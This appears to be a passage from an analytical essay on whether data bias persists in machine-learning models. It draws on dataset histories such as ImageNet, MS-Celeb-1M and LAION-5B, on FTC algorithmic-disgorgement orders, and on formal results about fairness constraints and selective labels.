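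Experiments can test the causal claim directly. A model with only two parameters is enough to show how a trace could survive. Suppose a pretrained hiring model calculates

score = *a* × test result + *b* × career break,

where "career break" is 1 for people who have had one and 0 for everyone else. Biased decisions in the old data have left *b* at −0.3. The firm now fine-tunes the model on accurate records, but nobody in those records has had a career break. Changing *b* would not change any of their scores, so training leaves it at −0.3. The next applicant with a career break loses 0.3 points, although every label in the new data was correct. If *b* had started at 0, she would have lost nothing after the same fine-tuning.

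Suppose that a fifth of the people in the records have had a break, that *a* is already correct, and that training reduces the average squared error with a step size of 0.1. Each step shrinks *b* by 4% (2 × 0.1 × 0.2), and half the penalty is gone after 17 steps. If only 1% have had a break, each step shrinks *b* by 0.2%, and halving the penalty takes about 346 steps. In this model, the old bias lasts longest for people who are rare in the new data.

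If the claim is right, the source model's bias should appear after adaptation even when the new data are clean. The new data alone should not explain the bias, so two models with different pretraining should still behave differently after fine-tuning on the same examples. If the two models behave alike, the claim fails for that task. Testing this requires varying one dataset while holding the other fixed, as several groups have since done with image and language models. Observing that biased pretrained models tend to become biased hiring models is not enough, because both datasets may come from the same society and contain the same prejudice, in which case the new data would have produced the bias anyway.

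The stronger the claim, the easier it is to refute. Thylstrup and colleagues use the word "determine", which suggests that fine-tuning can do little, and a few successful repairs would refute that. No experiment could refute the weaker claim that some trace survives somewhere, because the testers might have missed the inputs that reveal it. The firm would have missed them if it had tested its model only on people without career breaks. A useful version of the claim has to specify how large the effect is and where to look for it.

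Defenders of the causal claim seldom mention that if the traces of bad data survive, the traces of good data should survive too. Repairing data before pretraining could then benefit every model that developers later build on the result. The claim is therefore an argument against cleaning only the last dataset in the chain, not against data repair in general.

### Edge detectors, overwriting and ranking

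A trace of old data need not be political. The edge detectors in a network's first layer would probably look much the same whether it had learned from passport photographs or pictures of furniture. Amoore told The Good Robot's hosts that structurally similar networks can find breast tumours and guide autonomous weapons, which she takes to show that nobody can neatly sort good models from bad ones. The similarity could equally show that the shared parts have little to do with either purpose, and that the politics enters when someone decides what to build.

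Amoore's side can answer that engineers reuse much more than edge detectors. When they fine-tune a whole network, they also start from its later layers, which may respond to faces, clothing or whole scenes. With a language model, they reuse associations between words. A set of features can also serve people unequally even if no single feature looks objectionable, for instance if a network has learned to tell light-skinned faces apart much better than dark-skinned ones. These replies have some merit, but they make the argument depend on which layers engineers reuse and what those layers contain. Thylstrup and colleagues do not investigate either.

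Later training may also overwrite earlier training, as it did with the career-break penalty once there were enough examples. The best reply is that there often aren't enough examples, and that prompting a model involves no later training. Amoore and colleagues also quote OpenAI's admission, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, that the potential to generate harmful content remained "latent" in the pretrained model despite the company's safety measures. The admission supports their argument, especially since it went against OpenAI's own interest, but it concerns one developer's methods at one time.

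In *The deep border*, Amoore makes the stronger claim that corrections issued after a misidentification do not remove the racism from a neural network but "allow it to amplify". Her example is Amara Majeed, a Muslim American woman whose photograph the Sri Lankan authorities published in April 2019 as that of a suspect in the Easter Sunday bombings. By Amoore's account, a facial recognition algorithm had misidentified Majeed, and the police issued a correction later that day. The claim is reasonable as a comment on institutions, since a notice about one woman can make a faulty system look fixed. But Amoore does not compare a network before and after a change to its training data, so the case is not evidence about whether repairing data works.

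The thesis also applies to every model, so it doesn't help the firm choose between two, and neither does the claim that every dataset is political. As a partial answer, Jaton's 2021 paper proposes placing projects on a graph by how seriously their makers hesitated over three decisions: what problem to solve, which data to collect and how to label them. This would distinguish a team that argued for weeks over the meaning of "suited" from one that copied the definition from an old spreadsheet. However, the graph measures the care that went into a model, and careful people can still build one that rejects suited women. To find out whether either model does so, the firm would have to run both on applicants whose suitability it had established independently and count the mistakes.

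## Histories of datasets that were cleaned, withdrawn or reused

The governance claim, that nobody can trace or withdraw data once models have learned from them, is partly historical. Dataset makers have cleaned some famous collections and taken others offline, and researchers have studied what happened afterwards.

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, describe several ways to study such cases. A researcher can read the papers that introduced a dataset to learn how its makers justified their choices, and later papers that cite it to see how far it spread. Interviews, or months of observing a laboratory as Jaton did, can uncover decisions that nobody wrote down. All these methods have gaps, since makers forget things and a paper may cite a dataset without using it. None of them involves running a model, so they can establish that old data are still in circulation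 but not how the data affect a later model's decisions.

### How ImageNet got its categories and labels

A year later the same group published a history of ImageNet, *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021). Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor of computer science at Princeton, heard from the linguist Christiane Fellbaum about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in WordNet. Li decided to collect hundreds of pictures for each noun instead. She kept WordNet's categories, which the psychologist George Miller had drawn up to organise words by meaning.

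Li's team entered the nouns into image search engines and downloaded the results. Only about a tenth of the pictures matched the noun, so people had to check them. The team calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need 19 years to do this, so it instead used about 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments.

Each of these workers was given a preset category, such as "Burmese cat", with its definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. If enough workers agreed on a picture, it went into the dataset. A worker who thought "debtor" was an unsuitable category for photographs could decline to click, but the task gave her no way to challenge the category.

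According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, the dataset's makers assumed that everybody sees the same thing in a picture, so they treated the workers who labelled the pictures as interchangeable. They didn't publish the workers' pay or identities. The assumption is reasonable for a category like Burmese cats, but not for one like philanthropists. The paper relies mainly on researchers' papers, slides and talks, because the labellers left few records. These sources show how the makers thought about labelling, but not whether different workers would have picked different photographs.

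### The repair of the "person" categories

Li later joined an attempt to repair the part of ImageNet that deals with people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed its 2,832 categories of person in two rounds. Twelve graduate students marked every category that was offensive, such as a slur, or that might offend if applied to a stranger's photograph, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team recommended training models only on categories that averaged 4 or more.

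| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All categories of person | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both rounds | 158 | 133,697 |

The version of ImageNet released in 2021 contains only the last 158. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, credit the removals to Crawford and Paglen's critique. Yang and colleagues say they began the work in autumn 2018 and submitted their paper in August 2019, the month before *Excavating AI* appeared. The critique may still have sped up the removals. Crawford and Paglen had also put a demonstration online that attached ImageNet's labels to visitors' photographs. Five days later, ImageNet's makers took down about half of its pictures of people.

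The repair removed 94% of the categories, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. A word can be easy to picture even when a photograph can't show whether it applies. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 for how easy it is to picture, although a photograph of a woman doesn't show whose daughter she is. The remaining pictures were also unbalanced. In a sample of 13,900, an average of 6.2% of the pictures in each category showed somebody with dark skin, compared with 66.4% in "rapper".

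The team addressed the imbalance with a tool that discards pictures from the larger groups until the groups are equal or match another target the user chooses. The user therefore has to decide whether a category should reflect the world as it is. The team did not publish its labels for individuals' gender and skin colour, because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. This protects the people depicted but prevents outsiders from using the labels to compare a model's error rates across groups.

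Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, also found that the 2021 version still contained 25,593 pictures from the removed categories, because those pictures had carried more than one label. Some pictures formerly labelled "lover", for example, now appeared only as "bosom". They object more broadly to inferring a person's identity from a photograph. The objection is strong for surviving categories such as "stranger", which describes a relationship that no picture can show, and weaker for "skier".

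The repair did not change the 1,000-category subset that most people mean by "ImageNet". This subset has three "person" categories (bridegroom, baseball player and scuba diver), although Crawford and Paglen had described it as having none. People also appear in pictures from other categories, and a later check found faces in 17% of the subset's pictures. The subset's labels never included the slurs, so most models "trained on ImageNet" did not learn them from it.

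### Which version do models learn from?

The full dataset matters because engineers use it to pretrain larger models. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models trained on it, all from the biggest public library of pretrained vision models. Only one used the repaired version, while 24 used the official 2011 version, 32 used Google's copy, six used Microsoft's copy, and two used a version that an outside team had trimmed for efficiency. Developers trained 20 of the models after the repaired version came out, but used older data for 19 of them.

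This is good evidence that cleaning a dataset does little if nobody switches to the cleaned version. It doesn't show that engineers considered that version and rejected it, since several of the laboratories already had copies of the original, and a new model is easier to compare with an old one if both were trained on the same images.

The count of versions also doesn't show that the old categories harm anyone. When an engineer fine-tunes one of these models to recognise tumours, she usually replaces the list of possible answers, so the model can no longer label anybody a "loser". *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, from the research project Knowing Machines, asserts that the biases carry over into later uses even then, and gives predictive policing as an example. That could be true, since the model may retain the features it learned while telling "losers" from other people, but it would take an experiment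 to find out.

### Withdrawn faces that stayed in use

Some makers withdraw a dataset. In *Lines of Sight*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) describe how MIT took down Tiny Images, a dataset of 80 million small pictures, after outside researchers found offensive categories in it. They cite the case to argue that the categories removed from ImageNet survive in other systems, partly because of ImageNet's influence. But Tiny Images appeared in 2008, a year before ImageNet, and took its nouns directly from WordNet. Because ImageNet also drew on WordNet, the two datasets can share a fault without either having passed it to the other.

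The best evidence on withdrawal comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), which examined 946 papers that cited one of three face or person datasets, or a derivative of one. Two of the datasets were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrities' faces, and DukeMTMC, video footage of people on Duke University's campus. Their makers took both down in 2019, after critics objected to how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

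| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Original files still available | Yes, on two sites | None found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering pretrained models | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

The sample covers about a fifth of the citing papers, so the true number of uses in 2020 was probably several times higher. Peng and colleagues treat all their counts as minimums because nobody has a complete list of what people derived from each dataset. They also did not study companies' unpublished work.

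People continued to use DukeMTMC mainly through derived datasets. The most popular of these consists of figures cropped from the original video, and is used to test whether software can recognise the same person on a different camera. The post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* counted at least 135 papers that had used the footage since its withdrawal. A later piece by the same researchers, *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), reported that 116 of those papers used derived datasets.

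Some of these researchers may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft said only that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but the apology did not appear in any official notice about the dataset. Neither maker clearly told people to stop using the data. Peng and colleagues checked how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a permanent identifier to which a maker could attach a warning.

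Better records would therefore have prevented some of this use, so it only weakly supports the idea that data and models are inseparable. Also, the critics' main complaints about these two datasets concerned privacy and surveillance, so we can learn little about bias from the datasets' survival. The pretrained models are closer to what Thylstrup and colleagues had in mind, because someone who downloads one benefits from Microsoft's photographs without possessing them.

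The law on such models was unclear. Microsoft had restricted MS-Celeb-1M to non-commercial research, but only 3 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found kept this restriction, and the other 18 permitted commercial use. As anecdotal evidence, Peng and colleagues cite a contributor to an online discussion who wrote that practically everybody assumes a dataset's licence does not cover models trained on it, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

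### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is far larger than any of these datasets. The German non-profit LAION assembled it from a public index of the web and describes it as more than 5.85 billion entries that contain links to pictures but not the pictures themselves. Developers use the links to download the pictures, along with text that describes them. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on this dataset.

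In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that some of the links in LAION's dataset led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) put the number of images at over 1,000. LAION had filtered the dataset for illegal material before releasing it, but its filters missed these images. LAION then took the dataset offline.

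LAION released the repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had worked with Stanford and two child-protection organisations that keep lists of known illegal images (LAION, 2024). Comparing the dataset with such lists led to the removal of 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. That is about one entry in 2.6 million. The repair was possible because specialists had already identified and listed the images. Nobody has a comparable list of stereotyped pictures, and deleting a few thousand links would not remove a stereotype, because it usually comes from the proportions of a whole group of pictures.

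Cleaning the list of links had no effect on models already trained on the old one. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire such models and stop distributing them "where feasible". PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The removal stopped new downloads from that page, but people who already had the model could keep using and adapting it.

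### Interviews with dataset makers

In hindsight, flaws like these look like carelessness. For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset makers about their work. They did so in the summer of 2022, before the Stanford report. The interviews covered LAION-5B and C4, a collection of web text that a Google team filtered to train a language model.

Limited time and money explain much of the bias in datasets. One interviewee had helped to film people assembling IKEA furniture and wanted equal numbers of women and men. The team ended up with more men because it was short of time and money and did not want to discard recordings. The makers of the largest datasets could not look through everything they had collected. Some hoped that the size of a dataset would make the bad material insignificant, which might work for blurry pictures but not for a prejudice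 found throughout the web.

The C4 team used a public list of obscene words to try to remove pornography from the dataset. One member explained that editing the list would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the data. But the list already reflected somebody's beliefs, and in trying to stay neutral, the team adopted them without examining them. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQ readers and of text in minority dialects of English. The same member called the filter "boneheaded" and said that none of the nine people on the project had been responsible for the dataset.

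Jenia Jitsev, who worked on LAION-5B, said the team worried less about amplifying bias because it was mainly trying to reproduce earlier results. The TweetEval team, which combined existing collections of tweets, did not check them for bias because most of the collections had already appeared in published papers. Several interviewees left responsibility for bias to their lawyers or to the people who would use the data.

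The interviews also include reuse that doesn't appear in citation counts. Julian McAuley, who compiled a public dataset of Amazon reviews, said Amazon's own employees ask him about it. He thinks they probably use it while waiting for permission to work with the company's internal data.

Orr and Crawford do not claim that their sample is representative. Most employees of technology companies were reluctant to talk, and people describing their own past decisions may present themselves favourably. However, many interviewees volunteered faults that reflected badly on them. Their accounts support the critics' view that datasets contain the judgements of particular people under pressure. The accounts are also encouraging for anyone who wants to repair data, because a bigger budget or a better word list would have produced a better dataset.

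### Orders to delete models

A licence on data may not cover the models trained on it. But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered several companies that obtained data unlawfully to delete their models as well as the data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up a wrongful profit.

In an early example from 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms or equations derived from it. The clearest case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces it had computed without consent,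 and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs.

The FTC has since applied the remedy to other kinds of data. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from information that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In 2023 the commission required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and barred it from using such systems for surveillance for five years. An order that became final in January 2025 required the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historic location data and the products built from them.

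These orders treat the data's effect as surviving in the model after the data are gone, much as Thylstrup and colleagues do. Because the company has to give up the whole model, no one has to remove the influence of particular examples from a neural network. But an order binds only the company it names and the partners that company can instruct, and it depends on records of which models used which data. This approach would be much harder to apply to a public dataset with thousands of anonymous users.

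The FTC had to show only that Everalbum had used the disputed photographs to build its model, not that they had changed any of the model's decisions. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Everalbum could have retrained the same network on similar photographs from people who had agreed, and the new model might have made the same mistakes about the same faces.

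## What mathematics says about learning from biased data

We cannot tell from the histories of ImageNet and other datasets whether repairing the data would have changed a model's decisions. Mathematicians instead specify how the bias got into the data, then prove whether a learning program could still find the rule it would have learned from unbiased data. Such a proof applies only to bias that arose in the specified way.

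### Two worlds with the same records

The hypothetical firm hired 50% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. If its managers never hired anybody unsuited, the rate for women is the product of two numbers:

share of women who were suited × share of suited women whom the managers hired = 0.30

Perhaps half of the women were suited, the same share as among the men, and the managers hired only 60% of those suited women (0.5 × 0.6). Or perhaps 30% were suited and the managers hired them all (0.3 × 1). The records are identical in both cases, so a learning program will produce the same model. But the firm should have hired 250 women in the first case and 150 in the second, so the model must be wrong in at least one of them. More such records would only give a more precise estimate of the share of women hired, 0.30. Statisticians say that the share of suited women is not identifiable from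 these data.

Adding features doesn't help much. Even if the 100 rejected women had the same test results as the women who got jobs, the managers could still have been right to reject them, because the test might overrate women or the managers might have noticed something in the interviews that nobody wrote down. Without any assumption about the managers, the share of suited women could be from 30% to 100%. If we assume that the managers recognised at least half of the suited women, the range shrinks to 30% to 60%.

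*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) names two assumptions that people often make, usually without saying so, to choose between such worlds. The paper separates the qualities that ought to decide the matter, such as ability or perseverance, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as exam scores or questionnaire answers. "What you see is what you get" means that people's real qualities differ by about as much as their measurements do. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same mix of real qualities, whatever the measurements show. Of the firm's female applicants, 30% were suited under the first assumption and 50% under the second.

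Each assumption justifies a different remedy. If what you see is what you get, a firm can be fair by giving similar scores to people with similar records. If the groups are equal, it can avoid discrimination by giving them similar outcomes. But Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that if the firm equalises outcomes when the groups differ, it will disadvantage the better-qualified group.

Many cases fit neither assumption. In the hiring example, 40% of the women might have been suited, and the managers might have hired three quarters of those, or 30% of all the women. "We're all equal" can also be a moral position, which no data could confirm or refute. Someone who holds it may accept that the groups differ today because they went to different schools, but think the decision should disregard that difference.

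Even the factual version is usually hard to check. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime. The group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high, but the true rate typically can't be measured. Some recent software at least lets critics see which assumption to dispute. With *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a user writes assumptions about the source of bias into the program, for example that one group's labels are always correct.

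### When a fairness constraint recovers the right rule

If the firm accepts that men and women are equally suited, it may be able to learn the right rule without correcting any labels. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for the case where managers reject suited women at random. The firm trains its model to agree with the records as closely as possible, subject to equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of men and women among people whose label is "hired".

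The effect is clearest in the version of the example where the managers hired all 250 suited men but only 120 of the 250 suited women. The features still separate suited from unsuited applicants perfectly.

| Rule | Disagreements with the records | Share of "hired" people accepted (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the suited men and reject every woman | 120 | 100% / 0% |
| Accept everybody who is suited | 130 | 100% / 100% |
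| Reject everybody | 370 | 0% / 0% |

Without the constraint, the program rejects every woman, because this disagrees with the records least often. With the constraint, rejecting all the women would mean rejecting all the men too, which would disagree with the records far too often, so the program accepts everybody who is suited. It recovers the right rule even though more than half of the suited women have the wrong label.

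The method works because the constraint applies only to people labelled "hired". If the managers rejected suited women at random, the 120 they hired are a fair sample of all 250 suited women, and a rule that accepts a certain share of the sample will accept about the same share of the whole group. Equalized odds lacks this advantage because it also compares false positive rates. Accepting the 130 rejected women would count as 130 false positives under the recorded labels, so the right rule would fail the test.

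The theorem also covers features that predict suitability imperfectly. Let *r* be the proportion of applicants who are women, *η* the error rate of the best possible rule, which must be the same for both groups, and *ν* the probability that a suited woman gets the wrong label. If wrong labels are the only fault in the data, the constrained program recovers the best rule whenever

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

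In the table, *r* is 0.5, *η* is 0 and *ν* is 0.52, which gives 0.48. With *η* at 0.3 and *ν* at 0.6, the result is −0.02, and the program does best by rejecting every applicant. The method is more reliable when the disadvantaged group is small, because mistakes about the larger group then count for more. If women are no more than a quarter of the applicants and the best rule errs less than a third of the time, the method works for any *ν* below 1.

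Blum and Stangl also allow for women who are missing from the records. In that case a simpler repair, reweighting the data to equalise hiring rates, can fail. Suppose 400 women apply and 100 of them are suited, and a quarter of the men are suited too. Two thirds of the unsuited women's files are lost, leaving 100, and managers wrongly reject half of the suited women. The surviving records show 50 of 200 women hired, or 25%, the same rate as for men. Reweighting would therefore change nothing, although half of the suited women have the wrong label. The equal-opportunity constraint can still recover the right rule.

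All of this depends on the managers rejecting suited women at random. Suppose instead that 100 of the firm's 250 suited women are mothers, and that the managers reject all of them and hire the other 150. A rule that accepts suited men and suited women without children now matches the records perfectly. It also satisfies the constraint, because it accepts 100% of the "hired" people of each sex. The program will learn to reject mothers, and it will pass a fairness check on the same records.

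Partial discrimination can lead the constrained program to reject suited men as well as suited women. If the managers reject 80 of the 100 suited mothers and 20 of the other 150 suited women, the program does best by rejecting all the mothers and, to keep the two rates equal, about 33 suited men.

Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's conditions but still requires others. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of applicants and any family of rules, provided that the most accurate rule in the family is already fair and robust. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) notes that the unbiased data in the original theorem are "ideal" by construction, because the most accurate rule for them is guaranteed to be perfectly fair.

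The theorem therefore does not solve the problem of the two worlds. If the 130 women in the table really had been unsuited, for reasons the managers saw but the features did not record, the records would have been the same, and the constrained program would still have accepted all 130.

### Reweighting biased labels

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, by Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum, models the biased manager differently. This manager tries to be accurate but has a prejudice of a certain strength, so the labels are as close to the true ones as that prejudice allows. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They also assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure. If that measure is demographic parity, they are in effect assuming that the groups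 are equally suited.

Under these assumptions, the prejudice changes the odds of a positive label by a constant factor within each group. Suppose it divides women's odds of being labelled "suited" by four. Women with a 50% true chance of being suited have odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 4, so only 20% of them get the label. Women with an 80% true chance have odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 1, so 50% of them get it.

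An engineer can undo this by counting every woman with a positive label four times. In the first group of 100 women, the 20 positive labels then count as 80, against 80 negative ones, so the model learns a chance of 50%. In the second group, the 50 positive labels count as 200, against 50 negative ones, so it learns a chance of 80%. The same weight corrects both groups, and no labels change. The engineer doesn't need to know the weight in advance. The algorithm starts with equal weights, trains a model, measures the gap between groups, adjusts the weights to reduce it and trains again.

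If managers instead reject 40% of suited women at random, the 50% chance falls to 30% and the 80% chance to 48%. The odds shrink by a factor of about 2.3 for the first group and about 4.3 for the second, so no single weight can restore both. Each method corrects for a different kind of manager, and the firm would need to know which kind it has to choose the right one.

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose correct labels are known. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2" and set a target that about 10% of the model's predictions should be "2". The model then classified 96.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 88.2% without the correction and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. The method can therefore recover most of the accuracy lost to false labels when the target is right.

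Tests on data about people are harder to interpret. When the task was to predict high incomes in a census dataset, the method nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. But an error here means a disagreement with the recorded label. If the labels are biased, some of the added errors may be correct predictions, and there is no way to tell from the dataset how many.

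### When nobody knows how the rejected would have done

The firm could predict job performance instead of its managers' decisions, but it would know the outcome only for people it had hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects banks, which never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model can pass a fairness test on the people in such data and still be unfair to everybody else. Suppose 125 of the 250 suited men have strong test results and 125 have average ones, and the same is true of the 250 suited women. The managers hired all the men and all 125 women with strong results, but only 25 of the women with average results. The firm now ranks people by test result and chooses a cut-off for each sex that 80% of its successful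 past employees of that sex would pass, which is 200 of the 250 men and 120 of the 150 women it hired.

The following year, 250 suitable men and 250 suitable women apply, with the same spread of results. The adjusted model passes 200 of the men but only 120 of the women. All 120 women have strong results, because most of the women the managers had let in did too. The firm's pass rates for suitable applicants are equal at 80% on paper, but in practice they are 80% for men and 48% for women. The managers gave men with average results the benefit of the doubt, and the adjusted model reproduces that preference.

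Kallus and Zhou looked for the same effect in records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among people who had been stopped, it would target 11% of the innocent people in each racial group. Among innocent people in the city's whole population, they estimated that it would target 11% of white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that people who were stopped resemble others of the same race in the same precinct, which is doubtful because officers were supposed to stop people who looked suspicious.

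The firm can correct for this if it has also kept the rejected applications. Managers hired one in five of the suited women with average results, so the firm can count each of the 25 five times. The sample then represents all 250 suited women, and the cut-off is correct. This works only if, among women with average results, those hired are like those rejected, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". It also requires the managers to have hired somebody of each kind. If they had rejected every woman with average results, the sample would contain no women from that group to count more heavily.

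Work from 2026 still relies on these conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any algorithm could achieve. If past decision-makers saw information missing from the records, the data generally determine only a range for these combinations. The paper obtains exact answers by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

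*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but warns that that model's mistakes can amplify bias. Demographic parity doesn't require knowing outcomes, because a firm can check it by comparing selection rates, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

### When biased selection favours the rejected group

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, found that selective labels can also lead an algorithm to reverse human bias. They study decision-makers who hold one group to a higher standard and who see information missing from the records. The more biased the decision-makers are against that group, the more an algorithm trained on the outcomes will favour it.

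In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women submit identical written applications for a job. In each group, half give a strong interview and half a weak one, but nobody records which. Of those who interview well, 90% would do well in the job, compared with 50% of the rest, so the true average is 70% for both sexes. The managers hire all the men but only the 50 women who gave a strong interview. A model given only the written applications and each applicant's sex will learn one of the following, depending on the label it is trained to predict.

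| What the model predicts | Training examples | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well in the job | People hired | 70% | 90% |
| Getting hired | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Getting hired and doing well | All applicants | 70% | 45% |

In the first row the bias has reversed. The women who were hired were unusually good, so the model overestimates women in general. If the firm fills 100 vacancies by score, they will all go to women. If the managers had hired everybody, the model would have predicted 70% for both men and women. In the other two rows, the same managers' decisions produce a model that disadvantages women. The third label is a poor compromise because it counts every rejected applicant as somebody who would have failed.

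The saying "bias in, bias out" therefore does not reliably predict which group will suffer. The reversed model still overrates women by 20 percentage points, and its error grows with the managers' prejudice. Favouritism can backfire in the same way. If the managers had tried to help women by hiring all of them, but only the men who gave a strong interview, the model would have correctly predicted 70% for women but 90% for men, so men would have got the jobs.

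Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They simulated officers with different degrees of bias by deleting some searches from the data, and they hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm. As the simulated bias against African Americans increased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether officers would search someone placed more African Americans in that half. Because the bias was simulated, the exercise confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data, but not that it outweighed other kinds of bias in New York.

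Reversal also depends on several other conditions. The outcome must be free of bias, so reversal may not occur if the same managers also write the performance reviews. The data must include each person's group or allow the model to infer it, because otherwise the effect can be in either direction. The managers must also deliberately hold the groups to different standards. The result may differ if they rely on stereotypes or are worse at judging women.

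Kallus and Zhou's theorem and this one address different questions, so they are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other, especially as both pairs of researchers use stop-and-frisk data. Kallus and Zhou ask what unfairness remains after an engineer equalises the true positive rates in the selected data, and in their main examples the selection depends on recorded features. Rambachan and Roth leave the predictions unadjusted and let the selection depend on unrecorded features. A firm whose managers looked at both test results and interviews could have both problems.

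### Using chance to supply the missing information

A small amount of outside information can settle a question that a large biased dataset cannot. In the firm's original records, 350 women are marked "not hired". The share of them who were suited is 29% if the managers misjudged 100 suited women, and zero if they made no mistakes. Suppose a competent second panel reassesses 20 of these women, chosen at random. If 100 were misjudged, the chance that all 20 are unsuited is about one in a thousand.

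The biased labels themselves cannot replace this check. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a method that looks for label bias where a model's output differs from human labels for medical and other images. Without independently verified labels, the method can't show whether those differences come from biased labels, the model's mistakes or harder images. If the bias is severe enough, the model learns it and its output no longer differs from the labels.

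Sometimes an institution has already run something close to the right experiment. In New York, bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. We can observe whether a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and within a given court and time, cases are assigned to judges largely by chance.

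Imagine a judge who releases everybody. Because her defendants are a random sample, their rate of misconduct would equal the rate that all defendants would have if released. No such judge exists, but the others point towards her. If judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct in 24% of the cases they release, and the figures for judges who release 80% and 90% are 27% and 30%, a straight line through these points suggests 33% for a judge who releases everybody. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

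Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this method to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges. They trained an algorithm to recommend release without using race as an input. When it released as many people as the judges did, it released white defendants at a rate 10.4 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points. So about three quarters of the gap remained after accounting for potential misconduct.

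In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same economists corrected an algorithm's inputs. They found that Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, which could happen if past policing was biased. An algorithm that treats convictions as a sign of risk will then give Black defendants higher scores. The economists estimated this difference for each input and subtracted it before training. Removing every racial difference from the inputs could also have removed differences that reflect misconduct.

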